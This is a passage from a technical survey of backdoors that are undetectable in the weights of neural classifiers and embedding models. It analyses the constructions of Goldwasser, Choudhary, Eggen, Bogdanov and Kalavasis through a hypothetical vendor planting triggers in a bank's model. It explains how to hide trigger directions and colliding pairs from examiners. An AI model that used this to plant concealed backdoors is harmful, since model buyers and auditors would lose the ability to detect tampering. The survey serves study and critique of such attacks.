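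In the first version of the backdoor, ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ could differ from a half-integer by up to 0.1, and the key flipped 87% of predictions. Tightening this tolerance to 0.001 raised the rate to at least 99.8%. Six standard statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the model's behaviour, found no significant difference between backdoored and clean models.

These tests provide little evidence about whether CLWE is hard. They measure general properties that the layers hardly affect, such as the shape of a distribution, and none of them searches for a secret direction. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they chose dimensions for convenience, with at most 40 non-zero entries in the key, and that their results are not evidence of cryptographic security at that size.

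They also tried random keys, which flipped about 49% of predictions, and they take this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key. But it also means that someone without the key could probably overturn a given decision by trying a few random shifts. This would work because the shifts are long compared with the distance over which features stay similar. The average product of two inputs' features falls from 0.5 for identical inputs to below 0.004 for inputs a distance of 0.5 apart, and the key in this experiment has length 6.3. A random shift of that length scrambles the features of any such network, which fits the finding of Bogdanov and colleagues that outsiders can outdo this backdoor. The real key is more reliable, since it works on nearly every input at the first attempt.

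The key is also easy to expose, because anyone who sees an application before and after "cleaning" can recover s by subtraction. The bank could do this if a customer applies honestly, is refused and reapplies with a cleaned profile. Collins and colleagues note more generally that using one offset repeatedly could leave a pattern in stored inputs.

The bank can check a candidate for s against the weights by computing ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ for every feature. In an honest network, each result would lie within 0.001 of a half-integer with probability of only about 0.002, and the probability that all 1,200 would do so is below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. The bank can therefore use a single pair of applications to prove the existence of a backdoor that no efficient test could detect from the weights alone.

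The construction also depends on the features staying as Snoogle drew them. Most networks have several layers, and training adjusts all of them. If the bank trained the whole network further, the result would still be indistinguishable from an honest network trained the same way, by the Sunglass Lemma, but the backdoor might stop working. With a key of length 20, moving gᵢ by 0.0125 in the key's direction changes ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ by a quarter, and the key then shifts that cosine by a quarter or three quarters of a period instead of half. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in a network's random starting weights can survive such training, and Collins and colleagues did not test this.

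## Sparse secrets in the weights of ReLU and pretrained networks

Few networks today use cosine units. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is more common. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because ReLU has no period, Snoogle cannot reverse the sign of its output by shifting the input, as it does with a cosine. For ReLU networks, Goldwasser and colleagues instead give the random weights extra variance along one hidden direction. In May 2026, two papers tried to extend this idea to modern image classifiers.

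### Detecting extra variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction along which data vary most. Sparse PCA looks for such a direction among those with only a few non-zero entries. In the detection version of the problem, an examiner receives m vectors with d coordinates each and has to say which of two distributions they come from:

- the standard Gaussian N(0, I_d), which has variance 1 in every direction
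- the "spiked" Gaussian N(0, I_d + θvvᵀ), which has variance 1 + θ along a secret direction v and variance 1 in all perpendicular directions, where v has length 1 and k non-zero entries.

Suppose d = 4,096, k = 50 and m = 10,000. An examiner who knew v could measure the variance along it with a sampling error of about √(2/m), or 0.014, so even θ = 0.05 would stand out. Without v, the examiner would have to search about 10¹¹⁶ ways to choose the 50 non-zero positions, and some of these would show a high variance by chance. The largest chance excess grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of choices, and that logarithm is roughly k log d. An exhaustive search therefore works only if θ is at least around √(k log d/m), which is 0.20 here, ignoring constants. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) gives this threshold as the limit for any test,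 however slow.

Nobody can try 10¹¹⁶ candidates, but a fast test can estimate the covariance of every pair of coordinates. If the non-zero entries of v all have the same size, each pair of them has an extra covariance of ±θ/k, and each estimate has a random error of about 1/√m. The test therefore needs θ to be around k/√m, or 0.50 in the example. At that strength, 1,225 of the 8.4 million pairs have an extra covariance of ±0.01, which is about the size of the random error in every estimate. Ordinary PCA, which ignores sparsity, needs θ to be around √(d/m), or 0.64.

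*Computational Equivalence of Spiked Covariance and Spiked Wigner Models via Gram-Schmidt Perturbation* (Bresler and Harbuzova, 2025) reports that no known fast test beats the better of these two by more than logarithmic factors. A hidden direction with θ between 0.20 and 0.50 would therefore be detectable in principle, but not by any known efficient method.

### Why planted clique matters

The main evidence that the gap is real comes from a problem about graphs. If each pair of N points is linked with probability 1/2, the largest clique, a group in which every point is linked to every other, will have about 2 log₂ N members, or 27 for N = 10,000. To plant a clique, someone picks K points at random and adds all the missing links among them. An exhaustive search can detect a planted clique slightly larger than the natural ones, but the known polynomial-time algorithms need K to be around √N,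 which is 100 here. The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect cliques much smaller than √N. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) notes that decades of effort have not produced a better algorithm.

Brennan and Bresler turn such a graph into data for sparse PCA, so that a fast test for the hidden direction would also detect the clique. Earlier reductions turned each row of the graph's table of links directly into one sample. This lost information, because a clique forms a pattern in both the rows and the columns of the table, whereas independent samples share a pattern only across their coordinates. Brennan and Bresler instead turn the table into a covariance matrix, in which the clique's members become coordinates that vary together, and then generate samples with that covariance.

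They prove that detection is hard up to the limit of the known fast tests when k is well below both √m and √d, in a version of the problem that lets k and θ vary slightly. Part of this result would still hold if there were a better algorithm for planted clique. If an algorithm could detect cliques of size N^0.4, for example, the same limit would hold for k below about m^0.13, but for m = 10,000 that covers only directions with three or four non-zero entries.

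The conjecture gives a weaker guarantee than lattice problems do, because it implies only that a test's advantage tends to zero. The advantage cannot be negligible for every test, since an examiner can count links. Planting a clique of 27 among 10,000 points adds about 175 links, while the total varies by about 3,500 by chance, so counting has an advantage of about 0.02.

*Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (September 2026) still reported a gap between what is possible in principle and what efficient algorithms can do, citing reductions as well as lower bounds for two restricted classes of algorithms.

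### A one-layer ReLU network

In the construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the honest algorithm draws m standard Gaussian vectors gᵢ and computes the average

(1/m) · Σ ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩).

It approves the application x if this average exceeds a threshold it sets using the training data. Snoogle runs the same algorithm but draws the gᵢ from the spiked Gaussian, with a secret direction s. To get a refused application approved, it adds λs to the input for some λ, which changes only k coordinates and moves the input by a distance of λ. The extra variance along s makes both the positive and negative inner products larger in size, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the average rises. The backdoor can only turn refusals into approvals. As with the random-features backdoor, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can make the same change to other inputs.

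The undetectability claim needs a stricter condition than the 2022 paper states. In its lemma, which it attributes to Brennan and Bresler, the two weight distributions are indistinguishable when m is proportional to d, k is at most about √d, and θ stays below a constant. But if k is much smaller than √d, the fast covariance test works even when θ is very small. For example, with d = m = 10,000, k = 10 and θ = 1, each of the 45 pairs of secret coordinates has an extra covariance of 0.1, about ten times the typical random error. The largest random error among all 50 million pairs would be only about six times the typical one, so a short program would find all ten coordinates.

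Snoogle can avoid this by making θ smaller than k/√m, which is 0.1 here, but the paper's condition λ > 1/θ then requires a change more than ten times as long as the original input. Alternatively, it can keep θ fixed and choose k close to √d, which means changing about 100 of the 10,000 coordinates.

Constants matter in that borderline case. *Sparse PCA* (Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov, 2024) studies a fast method that transforms the covariance estimates, for instance by shrinking the small ones towards zero, before computing the main direction. It proves that when k is proportional to √m, this method always detects weaker signals than ordinary PCA. Snoogle would therefore have to keep θ below the weakest signal this method can detect.

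The key also gives its holder little exclusive power. For standard Gaussian weights, the average is close to ‖x‖/√(2π), or about 0.4 times the length of the input, so anyone can raise it by making the input longer. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, the key raises the average for an input of length 1 from about 0.40 to 1.20. An outsider who multiplies that input by 3 also moves it by a distance of 2 and gets an average of at least 1.20. For smaller λ, the outsider does better than Snoogle, although the outsider has to change every coordinate. The key would be more useful if the bank rescaled all inputs to length 1, because stretching would then have no effect, while the key would still raise the average to about 0.54.

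The same formula shows that the honest network is a poor classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues assume inputs of length 1, and all of these give an average of about 0.40, so the threshold separates them mainly through chance variation in the random weights. They describe the algorithm as a simple heuristic or a starting point for further training, and say they did not try to optimise it. Gaussian weights are a realistic reference for an untrained network but not for a trained one.

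### Hiding the direction in added noise

Choudhary and colleagues start from an image classifier that someone has already trained honestly. They leave most of it alone and alter only the fully connected layers at the end, which turn the features of an image into a score for each class. Each unit in such a layer has its own column of weights, w. In the columns they select, the three versions of the model compare as follows:

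- the original has w
- the clean reference has w + η, where η is Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every entry
- the backdoored model has w + η + ξs, where s is a secret sparse direction and ξ is a random Gaussian number with variance σ², drawn anew for each column.

The trigger is a small change to the image that pushes its features along s. Let θ = σ²/τ², and let m be the number of altered columns in a layer. By the theorem, the advantage of every polynomial-time examiner tends to zero if θ grows more slowly than k√(log d/m) in each layer, the number of layers is fixed, and sparse PCA is hard in this range.

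The proof for a single layer reduces sparse PCA to backdoor detection. Subtracting w from each altered column and dividing by τ leaves samples from a standard Gaussian for the reference model and from a spiked Gaussian for the backdoored one. Conversely, anyone with a sparse PCA problem can multiply the samples by τ, add them to the original columns and solve the problem by running a backdoor detector on the resulting model. Knowing the original weights doesn't help the detector, because the reduction already uses them.

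The argument is incomplete for networks with several layers. The secret direction in each layer depends on the random numbers ξ from the previous layer, and Choudhary and colleagues argue that no efficient examiner could recover these numbers. But an examiner might detect that two layers are related without recovering the numbers.

The theorem also needs a stronger hardness assumption than planted clique is known to imply. Brennan and Bresler prove hardness up to k/√m only when k is well below √m, but this construction alters so few columns that k is larger than √m.

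Choudhary and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, the small ConvNet and the larger ResNet-18, and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Images | Model | Accuracy, original / backdoored | Trigger success, original / backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 / 74.1 | 0.3 / 99.5 |
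| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 / 78.3 | 1.8 / 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 / 97.3 | 18.6 / 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 / 85.2 | 28.6 / 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 / 85.2 | 0.9 / 80.4 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 / 95.5 | 0.4 / 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 / 80.8 | 11.6 / 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 / 87.4 | 2.8 / 60.8 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 / 97.6 | 1.2 / 70.8 |

The backdoor clearly works, though on traffic signs its success varied widely from run to run. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, but a useless detector could easily have reached that by chance, because each comparison involved only ten backdoored and ten reference models. After fine-tuning on a few hundred clean images, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time for two of the CIFAR-10 models, but its success on ResNet-18 with house numbers fell to 3.1%.

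The theorem does not cover these models, because the hidden component is far too strong. θ should be well below k√(log d/m), which is about 0.8k for ResNet-18 with ten altered columns. The reported values are between 419k and 1,164k, and those for the other two networks are also hundreds of times too large. Choudhary and colleagues respond that θ/k does not increase with the width of the layer, which is compatible with a condition about growth. That is formally correct, but with ten columns and θ = 419k, the two sides of the condition would be equal only if the layer's width were a number with more than 700,000 digits.

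At this strength, having the original weights would greatly help an examiner. In ResNet-18, θ is at least 9,200, so the squared changes in an altered column add up to about 19 times what the noise alone would produce. A buyer of a modified version of a public model could check for this by subtracting the public weights from the modified ones.

Accuracy also separates the two distributions. The noisy reference models stay within about a quarter of a percentage point of the original, while the backdoored ConvNet and ResNet-18 models lose between 5.9 and 9.1 points on average. An examiner with a few thousand labelled images could measure a loss that large. The backdoored transformers lose less than 1.5 points.

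The experiments also depart from the theory in how s is chosen. The hardness assumption concerns a direction chosen at random, but in all the experiments s comes from optimising a trigger against the unaltered part of the network, which the examiner also has. Choudhary and colleagues argue that different random starting points lead to different directions, but they don't prove that an examiner who repeats the optimisation would learn nothing useful about s.

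The proof that the noisy copies are clean covers only inputs that the original classifies by a wide enough margin. In the experiments, however, the copies agreed with the original on 97.2% to 99.97% of all test images. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such copies, and they try to do without the noise.

### Directions that training has already created

A trained classifier must contain directions that separate one class from another. Eggen and colleagues increase the variance of the weights near the output along one such direction, such as the one from "deer" to "horse". They then look for a small change to deer images that moves the images' features in that direction. The reference here is the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. It is far more realistic than the other two references, but nobody has a formula for it.

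They describe detection as a choice between two hypotheses about a single set of weights:

- H₀: the weights come from the distribution of clean trained weights, which has some unknown covariance S.
- H₁: they come from a distribution with covariance S′ + θvvᵀ, where S′ is also unknown.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture that for some settings no practical test can reject H₀ with a useful probability of success, even if the examiner knows θ and v. They argue that trained weights already vary more in some directions than in others, so an unusually large variance could be an ordinary learned feature. For random weights, a theorem of Marchenko and Pastur gives the range in which the measured variances should fall, and a value above this range would be suspicious, but trained networks have variances above it even without a backdoor.

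This is a reasonable argument against that test, but it isn't a hardness result. The conjecture doesn't follow from planted clique or any other established problem, and the paper gives no range of θ for which it should hold. The conjecture also requires that the examiner cannot train clean models for comparison, but the definition of white-box undetectability allows this because honest training is a polynomial-time algorithm. A bank that could train a hundred clean networks would learn a good deal about S from them. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof, and that one would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which remains an open problem.

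The direction is not well hidden either. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the model and some images of the two classes can estimate it, although such estimates vary between training runs.

The experiments tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and on medical images of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue, covering 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair. In the backdoored models, the triggers succeeded on 85% to 100% of images. Overall accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points for the transformer and by up to 9 for ResNet-18.

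The same triggers often also worked on clean models. In five of the 16 cases, they succeeded on at least 80% of images without any backdoor, and altering the weights raised the success rate by no more than 11 percentage points. In other cases, the altered weights made a large difference. For one pair of blood cell types, the trigger never worked on the clean transformer but succeeded on 89% of images with the backdoored one.

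The detector Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that inputs can be moved into with unusually small changes, missed all 16 backdoors. Eggen and colleagues report that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable, but some of their results suggest otherwise. In one ResNet-18 tissue classifier, limiting the size of the weights reduced the trigger's success rate from 88% to 35% and lowered accuracy only from 87% to 84%. The trigger's success rate on the clean model was 27%.

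## Backdoors that leave the distribution of weights almost unchanged

An examiner with unlimited computing power could detect the random-features backdoor, because honest and backdoored weights come from clearly different distributions. In a 2026 ICML paper, Bogdanov and colleagues make the two distributions nearly identical, so extra computing power hardly helps the examiner. Their backdoor also has a different purpose, which is to let its holder change the input while the output stays almost the same.

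### Colliding pairs

An adversarial example is usually a small change to an input that causes a large change in the model's output. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defined an opposite kind, called invariance-based, in which the input changes enough that a person would classify it differently but the model's output stays the same.

Vaikuntanathan's *Cryptography and AI* illustrates both kinds with NeuralHash, a 2021 system from Apple in which a phone computes a short code for each photo and compares it with the codes of photos listed in a database. If someone can slightly alter a listed photo and get a very different code, they can evade the system. If they can give an innocent photo the code of a listed one, they can frame its owner.

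Making a classifier robust to small changes in an image can make it easier to attack with changes that alter the image's true class but not the classifier's answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took image classifiers that were provably robust to small changes and found changes of that size that altered an image's class according to human labellers. The classifiers still gave the same answers, as their robustness certificates guaranteed.

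Bogdanov and colleagues use a broader definition that leaves out the human judge. Two different inputs x and x′ form a δ-colliding pair for a model M if

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where the bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. The inputs may look alike or completely different. Choi and Wu show that the random-features backdoor can also produce colliding pairs, if Snoogle makes each inner product with the key close to a whole number instead of a half-integer. Adding the key then shifts every cosine by full periods and leaves it unchanged.

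### Three conditions on the network

The construction works for networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of independent standard Gaussian numbers, with m rows and n columns. It compresses the input, so m is smaller than n, and training never changes it.
- The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances by much. Their distortion β is the largest factor by which they stretch any distance divided by the smallest.
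- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random Gaussian matrices are a standard tool for compressing data. By a 1984 result of Johnson and Lindenstrauss, such a matrix, after rescaling, approximately preserves the distances between points chosen independently of the matrix. The theorem does not cover networks that train their first layer, as most do.

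The second condition rules out ordinary classifiers, including Snoogle's loan classifier. A layer that reduces 100 numbers to a single score maps many different inputs to the same output, so anyone can find colliding pairs. Suppose instead that Snoogle sells the bank an embedding model for finding similar customers. The model turns n = 10,000 whole numbers from a customer's records into m = 100 numbers.

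### Choosing the secret before the matrix

Given a Gaussian matrix, it seems very hard to find a list of plus and minus ones that the matrix almost cancels. Snoogle avoids the search by choosing the list first:

1. It draws a secret vector z of n random signs, each +1 or −1.
2. It draws each row a of the matrix from the Gaussian distribution, restricted to rows for which |⟨a, z⟩| ≤ κ√n.

For an ordinary Gaussian row, ⟨a, z⟩ is typically around √n, which is 100 in the example. Snoogle sets κ to a small multiple of 2^(−n/m), which here is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Drawing ordinary rows until one met the condition would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Snoogle instead picks an inner product from the allowed range and then draws a random row with exactly that inner product, which is easy with Gaussian vectors. Fixing the inner product moves each entry by only about 1/√n, or 0.01, compared with an unrestricted draw.

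Snoogle trains the later layers in the normal way. To make a colliding partner for any input x, it adds z. The first layer then returns

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

and the later layers cannot stretch the tiny difference by much.

The partner differs from x by exactly 1 in every coordinate. In an image with 256 grey levels, nobody would notice this, and a good model should ignore it anyway. Snoogle can add a larger multiple of z, but the result is always the original image with the same pattern of noise added. Vaikuntanathan describes the backdoor as producing "unrelated images with very close embeddings". With a single secret vector, however, Snoogle cannot make the second image unrelated to the first or choose what it shows, which it would have to do to frame someone.

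### Why the planted matrix looks honest

Snoogle is more likely to produce matrices that nearly cancel more sign vectors, so its matrix is not exactly Gaussian, even though z is random and the rows are Gaussian apart from one condition. Let N(A) be the number of sign vectors z for which every row of A satisfies the condition. If N(A) is twice the average, Snoogle can arrive at A in twice as many ways as at a matrix with the average count. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the planted probability density is the honest one multiplied by N(A)/E[N], where E[N] is the average count over honest matrices, so the two distributions would be identical if all matrices had the same count.

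A given sign vector meets the condition for one row with probability about 0.8κ, so the average, E[N], is about 2ⁿ(0.8κ)ᵐ. With κ = 2.5 × 2^(−n/m), this is about 2ᵐ, or 10³⁰ in the example. An honest matrix therefore also nearly cancels a very large number of sign vectors.

The proof measures how much the count N varies by comparing E[N²] with E[N]², which requires looking at pairs of sign vectors. If two sign vectors agree in exactly half their coordinates, they are perpendicular, and whether a row nearly cancels one is independent of whether it nearly cancels the other. Most pairs are slightly off perpendicular. If a pair has correlation ρ, a row that nearly cancels one vector is more likely to nearly cancel the other, by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ρ²).

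For random signs, ρ² averages 1/n. Over m rows, the effect raises E[N²]/E[N]² to about 1 + m/(2n), or 1.005 in the example, so N(A) typically differs from its average by about 7%. Bogdanov and colleagues find that this variation comes from the almost perpendicular pairs of vectors, because there are so many of them, even though their correlations are tiny. Pairs of almost identical vectors are too rare to cause most of it.

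As with the Sunglass Lemma, the closeness survives training as long as Snoogle does not use z again.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem uses the backdoor strength defined earlier:

strength = (smallest output distance an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output distance between x and x + z).

The first distance is over all pairs of different inputs that an outsider could produce from the full model, and the second is over all inputs x.

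For networks that meet the three conditions, with m growing at least as a fixed power of n but more slowly than n itself, the theorem has two halves. Up to logarithmic factors,

- the total variation distance between complete honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n)
- the strength is at least about 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), if worst-case lattice problems are hard.

For m = 100 and n = 10,000, the distance is about √0.01 = 0.1. The exponential factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and dividing it by √(nm) = 1,000 gives about 10²⁷/β.

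Vafa (2026) says in *Backdoors in ML* that the construction has no hard limit on depth, but the guarantee weakens with every layer. The networks use the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. With the common slope of 0.01, each layer can multiply the distortion by 100. Even if the weight matrices added no distortion, the guaranteed strength in the example would fall to about 10⁷ after ten layers and below 1 after fourteen.

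These figures also assume nearly exact arithmetic. Many networks compute with 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven digits, so rounding errors would hide a cancellation to one part in 10³⁰. The key could still produce outputs that agree to within rounding error.

### One model and many

A distance of 0.1 is far from negligible, and Snoogle can't reduce it to a negligible level. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that their bound is tight up to a logarithmic factor, and that a simple test, which adds up the squares of all entries of A, nearly achieves the bound. In the example, an honest matrix has a million entries, and the sum averages 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,400. Each planted row has lost almost all of its component along z, which lowers the average by 1 per row, or 100 in total.

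For a single model, this is weak evidence. An advantage of 0.1 would mean that the test is right 55% of the time in the distinguishing game. With the constants included, its advantage is only about 0.03, so it is right about 51.4% of the time. If the bank initially thought there was a 1% chance that Snoogle had cheated, a positive result would raise this to about 1.06%. No other analysis of the weights could do much better, however long it ran.

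A regulator who could examine many of Snoogle's models would do better. With about 1,300 independently drawn models, either all honest or all backdoored, the regulator would reach the right verdict 90% of the time. If the advantage per model were negligible, no polynomial number of models would give the regulator this accuracy.

Snoogle could make m/n smaller, but even compressing 10,000 inputs to a single number would leave a distance of around 0.01. The model would need at least 2¹²⁸ inputs to bring √(m/n) down to 2⁻⁶⁴.

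Using the same z in two separately drawn models would also ruin the statistical guarantee. In the example, the expected number of sign vectors that two honest matrices both nearly cancel is about 2⁻⁹⁸⁰⁰, so finding one would prove that somebody had planted it. An examiner with unlimited time could search for such a vector, but the theorem doesn't establish whether an efficient examiner could detect the reuse.

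### What still depends on hardness

Unlike the random-features backdoor, this one needs no hardness assumption for concealment. An examiner who tried all 2ⁿ sign vectors would find z along with around 10³⁰ others, and an honest matrix would have about as many. Hardness is needed only to keep outsiders from finding colliding pairs. If someone discovered a fast algorithm for lattice problems, Snoogle might no longer be the only one able to find these pairs, but a single model would still look honest.

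The third condition is essential for this. Since A has more columns than rows, linear algebra quickly gives nonzero vectors that A maps to exactly zero. If inputs could have any number of decimal places, an outsider could shrink such a vector to fit the allowed range. If inputs had to be whole numbers but could be arbitrarily large, the outsider could enlarge the vector until rounding hardly mattered. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies what remains possible when inputs must be whole numbers between −B and B.

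They measure success by contraction, the length of Ax divided by its typical value for an input of the same length. Their best algorithm goes through the columns one at a time, picking each coordinate of x to keep the running total short, and achieves a contraction of about √(m/n)/B. For B = 1 in the example, that is 0.1, although vectors with a contraction of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ exist. Allowing entries up to 255 would lower the algorithm's contraction to about 0.0004.

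Two kinds of evidence suggest that efficient algorithms cannot close this gap. The first is a reduction from worst-case lattice problems in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025). The reduction adds enough Gaussian noise to any lattice to hide its structure, which produces a random matrix. A sign vector that this matrix maps close to zero gives a way to combine the noise vectors into a lattice point shorter than the original basis vectors. An efficient algorithm for finding such sign vectors would therefore also find short lattice vectors. Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) use this approach to rule out contractions well below 1/(B√n), which is 0.01 for B = 1 in the example.

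The second kind of evidence covers the range almost up to 0.1, but only for restricted classes of algorithms. The 2025 paper shows that certain groups of good solutions, separated by angles within particular limits, almost never exist. This rules out algorithms whose answer changes only a little when a small part of the matrix changes, and many algorithms that process columns one at a time.

The lattice reduction applies to honest matrices, but an outsider attacks Snoogle's planted one. A total variation distance of 0.1 would not be enough to connect them, because an attack might work on a tenth of planted matrices and never on honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues rule this out using the ratio E[N²]/E[N]², which is about 1.005 in the example. They show that an attack that succeeds on planted matrices with probability p succeeds on honest ones with probability at least p² divided by this ratio.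 An attack that worked on one planted model in a thousand would therefore work on at least about one honest model in a million, and the hardness assumption rules out any success rate that isn't negligible.

### The strength of the 2022 backdoor

Outsiders can do better than the key-holder against the random-features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, so its strength is below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out. (The comparison there concerns changes that flip a label.)

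In the bank's example, that key has a length of about 21, while a random shift of length 0.5 is enough to scramble the features. An outsider who tried a few such shifts would probably flip the decision with a change about one-fortieth as long as the key, so a customer would have little reason to pay Snoogle.

Vaikuntanathan, also crediting Christ and Gunn, lists as an open question whether classifiers can have white-box undetectable backdoors whose effect no one can reproduce without the key. The new construction achieves this exclusivity for colliding pairs in embedding models, but the question about classifiers remains open.

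### Experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small embedding model for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The frozen first layer reduces each image from 784 pixels to 256 numbers. During training, a penalty kept the later layers from distorting distances too much. A simple classifier using the embeddings labelled about 89% of test images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network that meets the three conditions can learn useful embeddings.

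To make the change visible, the experimenters enlarged z before adding it to an image of an ankle boot. They first made all images greyer so that no pixel would leave the allowed range, and this lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. The altered boot's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a model of this shape. Because n/m is only about 3, the exponential factor is about 8, and dividing it by √(nm) leaves a strength far below 1. The distance formula gives 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the demonstration as a proof of concept and leave a precise estimate of the distance to future work.

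In a second set of tests, they planted a vector in small matrices with 100 columns and looked for competing vectors with entries −1, 0 and 1. They compared three methods: picking the shortest column, running the column-by-column algorithm, and rounding an exactly cancelled vector to whole numbers. For the last two, they took the best of 100 runs. The table shows the length of Az, where smaller is better.

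| Rows | Planted vector | Shortest column | Column by column | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The key did hundreds of millions of times better than the best algorithm, but the experiment used a far more exact cancellation than the statistical guarantee allows. Matrices of this size without a backdoor almost certainly have no sign vector that comes close to 10⁻¹⁰, so an examiner with unlimited time could recognise the backdoored ones. At the level the guarantee covers, the key would reach about 0.004 with 10 rows, roughly seven times better than the best algorithm. With 20 rows it would reach only about 0.2, and the algorithm would do better. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that such strong backdoors are no longer statistically hidden, but suggest that they may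 still be computationally hidden.

A fourth method, the lattice algorithm LLL, can find the planted vector if the cancellation is too exact. In tests on matrices with up to 50 columns and about 3.3 times as many columns as rows, it failed whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3). Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to defeat LLL on larger matrices. This is weak evidence, because lattice software can use exact arithmetic in higher dimensions and there are stronger algorithms than LLL.

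The rows of a planted matrix also passed a standard normality test. That test measures the shape of the distribution of entries, which the planting barely affects. In these experiments z consisted entirely of ones, so anyone who added up a row would have noticed that the total was almost exactly zero.

### Proving who trained a model

The same secret can serve as proof of who trained a model. The trainer reveals z, and a verifier queries the model on two inputs, the all-zero vector and z. The verifier accepts if the outputs are far closer than any outsider could have made them, and needs no access to the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, under the same lattice assumption, an outsider who has the complete model can pass the check with only negligible probability.

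Once z is public, anyone can repeat the proof. As with the random-features key, z also leaks if somebody sees an input before and after the trainer adds z to it. To make the proof reusable, Bogdanov and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that the trainer knows a suitable z without revealing it. Such proofs are often slow, but the researchers expect one to be practical here because the check is simple.

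The guarantee applies to the model exactly as its trainer released it. A thief who can edit a stolen copy could plant a second vector in its first layer, changing each weight by only about 0.01 in the example. The thief could then pass the check with the edited copy, while the original trainer's z would cancel much less exactly than before. A court would need other evidence, such as a dated record of the original weights, to settle the dispute.

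## Hiding a backdoor by obfuscating the whole model

The signature backdoor works in any model, but anyone who reads the weights can find its verification routine. The backdoors that stay hidden from such a reader work only in particular kinds of network or against an artificial reference. Kalavasis and colleagues construct one that works in any neural network and that no polynomial-time examiner can detect in the weights, but their construction assumes that honest vendors also scramble their models with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

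### What obfuscation promises

Ideally, an obfuscated program would give the same answers as the original, and its code would reveal nothing that people couldn't learn by running it on inputs of their choice. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, and they proposed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as a weaker goal.

An iO obfuscator works on Boolean circuits, which compute on bits using AND, OR and NOT gates. It is a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with two properties:

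- The obfuscated circuit gives the same output as the original on every input.
- If two circuits C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input, then iO(C₀) and iO(C₁) are computationally indistinguishable.

A vendor can easily obfuscate a very small program by publishing a table of its answers to all possible inputs. Two programs that always give the same answers have the same table, so the table doesn't reveal which one the vendor started with. A table for 20 input bits has about a million rows, but one for 64 bits has 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so programs with longer inputs need a more efficient method.

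iO hides a secret in a circuit if another circuit of the same size computes the same function without containing the secret, because the obfuscated versions of the two are indistinguishable. If every circuit that computes the function reveals the secret, iO doesn't protect it.

### Why obfuscating the signature backdoor is not enough

Suppose Snoogle adds the signature backdoor to the bank's loan model and obfuscates the result. Proving the backdoor undetectable would mean showing that this model is indistinguishable from an obfuscated clean one. But iO guarantees this only for circuits that agree on every input, and the clean and backdoored models disagree whenever an application carries a valid signature. Nobody without the signing key can efficiently find such an application, but the iO guarantee applies only if none exists. The bank may still be unable to detect the backdoor, but iO doesn't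 prove it.

Kalavasis and colleagues solve this with a lock that may or may not have a key. The hash lock described earlier stores a value c and opens for any password b with f(b) = c. It always has a key, because the vendor computes c from a password. Kalavasis and colleagues replace the hash with a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches n bits to 2n. The model stores a string r of 2n bits and checks whether G(z) = r, where z is n designated bits of the input. If Snoogle picks a random seed s and stores r = G(s), then s opens the lock. If r is a truly random string, almost certainly no seed opens it. No efficient examiner can tell the two kinds of string apart.

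The full design also requires a signature. The input consists of its main part w, the n bits z and a signature σ. Let C be the circuit of the honest model, and let Ĉ be the circuit Snoogle wants to put in control, which for the loan model can simply approve everything. The circuit with stored string r is
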